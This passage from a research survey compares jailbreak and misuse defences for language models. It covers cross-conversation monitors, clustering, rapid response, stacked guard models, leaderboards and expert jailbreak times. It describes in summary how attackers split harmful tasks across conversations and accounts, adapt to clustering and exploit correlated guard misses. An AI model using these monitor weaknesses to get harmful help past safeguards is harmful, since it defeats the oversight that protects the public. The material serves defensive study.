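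All of this requires the provider to store what people write. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable so that it can study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks, and admits that the policy causes real problems with customers. Keeping data longer would help the provider detect slower campaigns, but it would also expose more private text if someone broke in. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treats its false positives as an ethical problem as well as a technical one.

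### Detecting divided tasks

The parts of a divided task are hard to recognise one at a time, even for a classifier trained on examples. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama Guard to detect prompts derived from dangerous biology and computer security questions. It ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 89% of the time for jailbreaks but only 76% of the time for the parts of divided tasks, compared with 50% for random guessing.

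They then kept a record of each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them together. Keeping the most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent stops a long run of ordinary requests from pushing out the evidence. This method raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but the fine-tuned Llama Guard's only from 0.76 to 0.79. Attackers who adapted to the record could still drive up false positives considerably.

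The 2026 cluster monitor doesn't depend on accounts. Brown and colleagues tested it on hacking tasks split into parts and hidden among harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught split tasks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of agent attack. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the cluster monitor caught 65.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for a standard monitor. It also caught attacks up to about 30% earlier.

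When set to catch 85% of attacks, the cluster monitor refused something in 4.30% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor. In a sample of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, that is about 1,170 harmless conversations interrupted instead of 2,450. This is an improvement, but false alarms still far outnumber attacks. Real traffic probably contains a smaller share of attacks, and the cluster monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless share grew.

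A monitor also has to raise its alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor variants on about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. They called a flag well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the harmful goal. Most monitors caught 78% to 96% of divided tasks at a false positive rate of 10%, which would be far too high for a public chat service. But even the best monitor's first flag was well timed on only about half of the tasks.

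Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early flag still stops the attack, so the lower figure understates the protection. But the early flags suggest that monitors react to how a conversation sounds before the agent has done anything harmful. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors told to judge its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations on most models.

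Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *TwinGate*, a monitor for a provider with no usable account data. They trained a small model to give similar vectors to the parts of one harmful task, even when the parts are worded very differently. A second model, without this training, measures ordinary similarity, which helps the system avoid treating everyone who asks about a subject as one attacker. On harmful tasks absent from training, TwinGate's detection rate was above 76%, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. Both models run while the main model is reading the prompt, so they add very little delay.

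A provider can't always tell from requests alone who will combine the answers. Three strangers who each ask one question can look the same as one person who asks all three from separate accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that none of ten monitoring policies stopped attacks split across accounts without blocking more than 1% of harmless requests for the same material or more than 0.5% of unrelated requests. The paper concludes that a provider needs something more, such as reliable links between accounts, a barrier to creating new identities, or control over how people use the answers.

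### Clustering against repeated jailbreak attempts

Brown and colleagues' monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks when red-teamers attacked it for two months, because people reused variations of the same attack across accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues directly tested this kind of monitoring against jailbreaks in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (November 2026).

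They built their own version of the cluster monitor, in which a second model, the group judge, reviews a cluster once it has five different requests. If the group judge classifies the requests as an attack, the system blocks every later request that joins the cluster.

The tests used 35 harmful requests from *HarmBench*, most of them hard to jailbreak, and the attacker learned only whether the system had blocked each attempt. Clustering reduced the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search, from 77% to 0%, and PAIR's from 80% to 9%. It also raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.35% to 3.5%. A real service would probably block more harmless requests, because the researchers had removed borderline ones from the test set.

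Better instructions for the model that judges single requests reduced the success rate of a strengthened version of PAIR from about 26% to 0% on 15 requests, without increasing false positives. Another design grouped requests by their text, by a neutral summary and by a guard model's activations, then arranged the clusters into larger families that the system could block together. The model that judged groups read only the summaries, which should reduce how much private text the monitor handles. Attacks adapted to clustering still got most requests past every version, and all of them in some tests.

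Sabolić and colleagues still consider stateful defences promising. They suggest replacing general-purpose models with classifiers trained for the task, and improving the group judge's instructions to reduce false positives. They add that a defence that links requests by something other than similar meaning may not have the same weaknesses. This is consistent with the argument for better identity checks, though these would reduce users' privacy.

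### Rapid response

A provider that expects attackers to find jailbreaks can try to make each one stop working soon afterwards. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed doing this in three steps:

1. The provider finds a few successful examples of a new kind of jailbreak.
2. A language model writes variants in the same style, aimed at other harmful goals. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 for each kind.
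3. The provider fine-tunes an input classifier on the examples, the variants and ordinary requests, then sets its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.

The tests covered six kinds of jailbreak and three models, including GPT-4o. After the classifier had trained on one example of each kind and its variants, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on altered versions it had not seen. With these reductions, a 48% success rate would fall below 0.2% and 3.2%, respectively. Without the variants, the average success rate across both sets was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 variants.

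Rapid response resembles adversarial training, except that real attackers search for the attacks and the training continues after release. As Nasr and colleagues point out, adversarial training fails once the attacks change. Rapid response involves retraining each time this happens, so its success depends on speed. The 2024 figures don't show how well it would work against an attacker who keeps adapting, because the altered attacks were fixed in advance. Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider could recognise successful jailbreaks afterwards, which is hard when the parts of an attack look harmless.

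Developers now combine rapid response with other ways of finding attacks. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed rapid response alongside real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and threat intelligence. Offline monitoring reviews conversations after the user has received answers, so it can use slower models. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report jailbreaks instead of using or selling them. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic also accepts reports of possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne.

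A fix can still take weeks. Fable 5 returned 19 days after Anthropic suspended it, though the date also depended on the government. A less urgent update to its biology classifier took Anthropic several weeks. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this problem by giving a higher score to jailbreaks that attackers can easily find and use, and Anthropic can raise the rating further if no fix is likely soon.

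### How long a jailbreak stays useful

The value of a jailbreak depends on how long it works. If it provides r useful answers a day, the provider takes D days to detect it and then P days to patch it, the attacker gets:

$$r\,(D + P) \text{ answers}$$

Suppose an attacker spends 100 hours finding a jailbreak that gives 20 useful answers a day. If the developer takes 30 days to detect it and another 20 to patch it, the attacker gets 1,000 answers, each requiring six minutes of searching. If the developer responds ten times faster, detecting it in two days and patching it in three, the attacker gets 100 answers, and the search time per answer rises tenfold to an hour.

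Whether that prevents harm depends on how many answers the attacker needs. A project that needs 60 answers would take three days at this rate, so even the five-day response would be too slow. But the provider can ban the account as soon as it detects the attack, after two days and 40 answers. The attacker then needs a second account to finish, so the ban helps only if new accounts are hard to get. If the attacker publishes the jailbreak, many more people can use it before the provider patches it, although the provider will probably notice it sooner.

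Some harms need only one answer from the model, and banning the user afterward can't undo them. A banned user still has the instructions for a weapon, and ransomware keeps running after its author loses access to the model. Pramod and colleagues point out that stolen data can't be recalled either. For such harms, the provider has to block the first dangerous answer, so monitoring can't replace a classifier that works in real time. Monitoring and bans are better suited to fraud or long hacking campaigns, in which the attacker needs the model's help repeatedly.

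None of this works on a model that people have downloaded, because the developer can't see their requests, link their sessions, close their accounts or make them use a retrained classifier.

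## What comparisons of defences show

Researchers mostly test their own defences, using attacks, harmful requests and a judge they chose themselves. If one study reports an attack success rate of 5% and another reports 20%, differences between their tests may explain the whole gap. A fair comparison changes only the defence, so the model, the attacks and the number of attempts stay the same.

Few comparisons come close to this, and the careful ones tend to be narrow. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, compared data filtering with circuit breaking on matching models but didn't cover classifiers. For commercial systems, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

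### One narrow task

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the problem as easy as they could. The defences had to block only help with making a bomb, and an answer counted as a jailbreak only if it gave usable details that went well beyond an encyclopaedia article. People judged the answers, because a developer could install an automatic judge as a filter, and the filter would then score perfectly however many dangerous answers it missed.

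They tested refusal-trained models from OpenAI and Anthropic, versions of GPT-3.5 that they fine-tuned on attacks, and several classifiers. For the fine-tuning, which they call "static adversarial training", they chose 3,725 attacks in advance and did not search for new ones as the model changed. The results are therefore weak evidence about methods such as R2D2.

The table gives attack success rates for GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning and for three versions with different shares of attacks in the training data.

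| Attack | Before | 11% attacks | 15% attacks | 16% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321 existing jailbreaks | 4.36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 0.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A request the researchers found by hand | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| An automated search | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |

All three versions look perfect in the first two rows, where the attacks resemble the training data. Their ranking reverses between the last two rows. Each figure for the hand-found request is based on only ten answers, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

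Wang and colleagues used a different measure for classifiers. They calculated the harm-score threshold needed to block every successful jailbreak they had found, then the percentage of ordinary instructions the classifier would refuse at that threshold. For example, if three successful jailbreaks score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the threshold has to drop to 0.3. If 12% of ordinary instructions score 0.3 or higher, the result is 12%. They counted any result over 5% as a failure.

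All five existing classifiers failed against at least one kind of attack. The one built on GPT-4o, the most capable model of the five, did best against the request found by hand, which it could have blocked while refusing only 0.24% of ordinary instructions. It did worst against a handwritten attack aimed at the classifier itself, which it could have blocked only by refusing 100% of ordinary instructions.

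The researchers' own classifier, which reasons through the whole exchange before deciding, scored 0.12% against four kinds of attack. But it missed one of the 321 existing jailbreaks. Because it answers only yes or no, with no threshold to adjust, it could block that jailbreak only by refusing everything, so its score for the collection was 100%. As an attack success rate, this result would be 0.3%. The harsher measure makes sense if even one set of working instructions is unacceptable, but it can't be used to compare classifiers with the fine-tuned models, which Wang and colleagues scored by attack success.

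Newer defences have the same problem. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported getting past all 12 that they re-tested. They say their figures are not necessarily comparable between defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to beat it, so a defence that failed 98% of the time may be no weaker than one that failed 90%.

### Fifteen defences under the same rules

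The broadest controlled comparison is Luo and Han's *CASCADE*, published in September 2026. It covers 19 attacks and 15 defences, with 100 harmful goals and one judge throughout. Attacks of the same family got the same number of attempts at each goal, between 5 and 80 depending on the family. With a budget of 15 attempts, for example, an attack with five variants could try each one three times, while an attack with a single template could try it 15 times. A defence was counted as failing on a goal if any attempt succeeded.

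From the 19 attacks, Luo and Han picked five effective ones of different types and ran them against the defences. They scored each defence by its average reduction in attack success:

$$\text{average reduction} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\text{ASR}_a - \text{ASR}'_a}{\text{ASR}_a}$$

Here A is the set of attacks, and ASR and ASR′ are an attack's success rates without and with the defence. If one attack's success rate falls from 100% to 20% and another's from 90% to 45%, the relative reductions are 80% and 50%, and their average is 65%.

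They also measured usefulness by having a judge model compare answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's answers. The table shows selected results. Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Llama Guard 3 are trained guard models.

| Stage | Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard | Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
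| Input guard | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Input guard | WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Input guard | The last three together | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| Input modification | RPO | 2.2% | −16.3% |
| Input modification | Examples of refusals in the prompt | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Input modification | Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Input modification | Examples and self-reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Output guard | Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | −4.1% |
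| Output guard | WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Output guard | Both together | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Output guard | Both, with two more guards | 87.6% | −9.1% |

Most of the trained guards did far better than any defence that only adds text to the prompt. Prompt Guard 2 performed best relative to its size. With only 86 million parameters, it halved attack success with almost no loss of usefulness.

Luo and Han then combined stages and recommend three set-ups for different priorities. The delay is for Llama 3.1 8B on one H100 processor.

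| Priority | Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in usefulness | Size of guards | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a self-reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory | Two input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

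The security and usefulness columns describe different models. Luo and Han measured attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are old and easy to jailbreak, and usefulness on three newer models. They chose the older models for the attacks because attacks on the leading commercial models almost never succeeded in trial runs, which left little for a defence to reduce. They also repeated the test on two small models from 2026, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 200 goals from *HarmBench*, and the three combinations reduced attack success by 84.8% to 100%.

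That second test also included 250 harmless requests from XSTest, none of which the undefended models refused. The two larger combinations blocked between 7.2% and 8.0% of them, and the low-memory one blocked 1.2%. But the low-memory combination lost the most usefulness on ordinary instructions, so how a developer ranks the three would depend on whether they care more about borderline questions or everyday answers.

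*CASCADE* used only single-turn attacks and did not adapt them to the defences. Luo and Han chose attacks that succeeded against undefended models, which could leave out an attack that is weak in general but works well against a particular guard. Before testing the defences against attacks, they ranked all 15 by usefulness and dropped four, including SmoothLLM and the windowed perplexity filter. They tested only defences that leave the model's weights alone, so the results can't show whether a stack of guards is better than adversarial training or adds much to it.

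### How much a second layer adds

As with a probe and a classifier, two guards that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they coincide. Most real pairs fall between these extremes. With m₁ and m₂ for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the errors, the share that gets through is:

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

If two guards each miss 10% of harmful inputs and their errors have correlation ρ, both guards miss 1% + 9% × ρ of those inputs. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

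The *CASCADE* results suggest that output guards miss many of the same attacks, and that adding more guards of the same kind soon stops helping. Llama Guard 3 alone left 33.0% of attack success in place, and WildGuard alone left 29.2%. Running both would leave about 9.6% if their errors were independent and 29.2% if they overlapped completely. The measured figure was 16.3%. With all four output guards, independence predicts 2.7%, but 12.4% remained. This comparison is rough because the figures are averages over several attacks, each with many attempts. A probe may complement a text classifier better than a second text classifier would, since Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier rank attacks less similarly than two text classifiers do.

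Layers also add up their false positives. If each of two guards wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests and either can block alone, together they block up to 2%. A developer could instead require both guards to agree. With independent errors, this would reduce false positives to 0.01%, but the pair would miss 19% of attacks, because an attack would need to fool only one of them:

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

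All of these calculations treat attacks as arriving at random. Real attackers reuse what works, so the attacks that reach a well-known pair of guards will tend to be ones that both miss. Estimates based on independence measured on a fixed set of attacks therefore overstate how well the pair will perform in use.

### Four commercial systems

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI launched a leaderboard that tests commercial models with their providers' safeguards in place. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and recombined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 designed by an experienced red-teamer. The harmful goals covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 goals in each. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on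 at least 54 of the 72 goals (75%) in a domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For cyber goals alone, the attacker's cost for Grok 4.5 was $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

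The two highest figures are minimums because the search found no universal jailbreak. If a share p of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the test can't rule out a rate of about one universal jailbreak per 330 attacks. A longer search that also found none would have produced a higher minimum for the same model.

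The judge was strict. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels, it missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of other answers. If those rates applied evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the goals to reach the 75% threshold:

$$0.764 \times 0.98 + 0.023 \times 0.02 \approx 0.75$$

In biology, the judge missed about a third of true jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on every goal would score only 67% and fall below the threshold for success. The miss rate can't be the same for every attack, since ten expert attacks passed the threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. None passed on Grok 4.5, but the judge's misses make this weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Timm and colleagues say the judge's errors don't affect the order of the models, which is probably right because the gaps between the models are so wide.

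A larger limitation is that all the attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a live model because of their cost, although they note that these can work particularly well against the best-defended systems. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that also tested Fable 5, found one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 came out, and that OpenAI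 acted on the ones it was shown.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure how many harmless requests a model refuses. This matters for Fable 5, which FAR.AI tested in mid-July. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology blocked, and didn't let most harmless biology through until an August update. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

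### Why a system's score can't credit one part

Commercial systems may combine refusal training, reasoning, probes and classifiers, and an outside tester mostly sees whether a harmful answer came back. Suppose one company's model refuses 90% of attacks and its classifier catches 95% of the rest. Another company's model refuses only 50%, but its classifier catches 99% of the rest. Both systems let through 0.5%:

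$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.50 \times 0.01 = 0.005$$

Two companies' systems could get the same score on a leaderboard even though one company's model would be much safer than the other's if someone stole the weights and ran it without the classifier. To find out what each part of a system contributes, a tester has to switch the parts off one at a time, which usually only the developer can do.

Timm and colleagues credit the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. This explanation is plausible and fits Anthropic's red-teaming of four successive classifier systems. But the four companies on the leaderboard also differ in their models, training data and policies, so the scores don't show how much of Fable 5's resistance comes from its classifiers, or whether adversarial training contributed.

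### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It defines this as an attack that works across a range of harmful requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the older system and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long.

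Some of this gap depends on what attackers already knew. A publicly known jailbreak worked on the older system, but the expert had to invent one for the newer system. A single unpatched public jailbreak can therefore cut the time needed to break a system from hours to minutes, however good the rest of the system is. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

The differences within a single model can be almost as large. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have put most of their effort into a few subjects, and a classifier trained on biology does not protect against fraud. Davies also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

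More capable models were not reliably safer. In a public contest in which people attacked AI agents, scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences, and notes that the recent progress followed new safety training, real-time monitoring and faster fixes for jailbreaks. Companies introduced these at around the same time, so it is unclear how much each added to the hours needed to find a jailbreak. Those hours also depend on the skill and luck of a small team, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer.

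### What can reverse a ranking

Which of two models looks more robust can depend on the attack. Luo and Han tried one ready-made attack that succeeded on 2% of goals with Llama 2 and 100% with Llama 3.1, and another that succeeded on 97% with Llama 2 and 30% with Llama 3.1. Human attackers can also reverse a ranking. Cygnet did better than plain rerouting in automated tests, but human attackers jailbroke it more often.

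The number of attempts matters because defences fail in different ways. Suppose one defence always fails on the same 10% of goals and never on the others, while a second has a 3% chance of failing on any goal at each attempt. After one attempt, the second looks better, at 3% compared with 10%. After 80 attempts, the first is still at 10%, but the second has reached

$$1 - 0.97^{80} \approx 91\%$$

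Luo and Han's figures for plain harmful requests, sent with no attack at all, show models close to both patterns.

| Model | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% |

The attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 7% after five attempts to only 11% after 80. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached about 69%, so the model seems to have answered a few borderline requests and refused the rest almost every time. Repeated attempts raised the success rate much more against Vicuna.

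Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are useful for comparing the two models against casual misuse, but they don't show which would better resist someone who tries a hundred times.

Using a different judge can also change how defences rank, especially when a defence changes what a failed answer contains. For example, the circuit-broken Llama 3 that Simko and colleagues tested scored far better when the judge checked for usable instructions. This check greatly improves the scores of defences that leave attackers with unusable text, but not of those that produce plain refusals.

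How defences rank depends on the type of harm. Expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the number stayed about the same or rose in the other four domains.

### Adversarial training and the alternatives

The table compares the approaches on their evidence, weaknesses and costs. The figures come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the approaches.

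| Approach | Best evidence | Characteristic failure | Cost to harmless use | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | R2D2 held GCG to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat | Attacks unlike those in the training search | From about half a point to two points out of ten on MT-Bench | Stays, but further training can undo it |
| Filtering or rewriting the prompt | A perplexity filter cut GCG from 58% to 1% on Vicuna | Harmful requests in fluent language | The filter blocked 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions | The user can leave it out |
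| Representation rerouting | Skilled people jailbroke it on 51.7% of requests, compared with 75.4% for latent adversarial training | Adaptive attacks and long conversations | Little on everyday requests, but many refusals on sensitive subjects | Stays, but even harmless further training can undo it |
| Activation steering | AlphaSteer cut static attacks from 79.4% to 2.7% | Requests that don't trigger the steering | Refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks | The user can leave it out |
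| Reasoning about the request | 92% of o1's answers to difficult harmful requests were safe, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o | Ambiguous requests, and attackers who keep rewriting | Delay, and over-refusal in some models | The training stays, but the user can cut the reasoning short or retrain the model |
| Removing knowledge | Filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training | The prompt or a search tool supplies the missing facts | Little general loss, but legitimate users lose the subject too | Stays, and resists further training better than the other methods |
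| Probes | About 1.4% of recorded attacks got past a probe that blocked 0.1% of ordinary conversations | Attacks that adapt, and harm hidden in long inputs if the probe averages its scores | More flags on harmless science questions | The user can leave it out |
| Classifiers that read the exchange | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 red-teaming queries, with a probe as the first stage | Occasional universal jailbreaks by experts | 0.05% of traffic for a narrow set of weapons, and far more with a wide safety margin | The user can leave it out |
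| Monitoring across conversations | Clustering cut PAIR from 80% to 9% | Tasks split across accounts, and harms that need only one answer | 3.5% of harmless requests blocked in one test, and stored conversations | Does not apply, since no provider sees the traffic |
| Several guards together | A 97.4% reduction in static attacks in *CASCADE* | Attacks that every layer misses | 7.6% to 8.0% of borderline harmless requests blocked | The user can leave them out |
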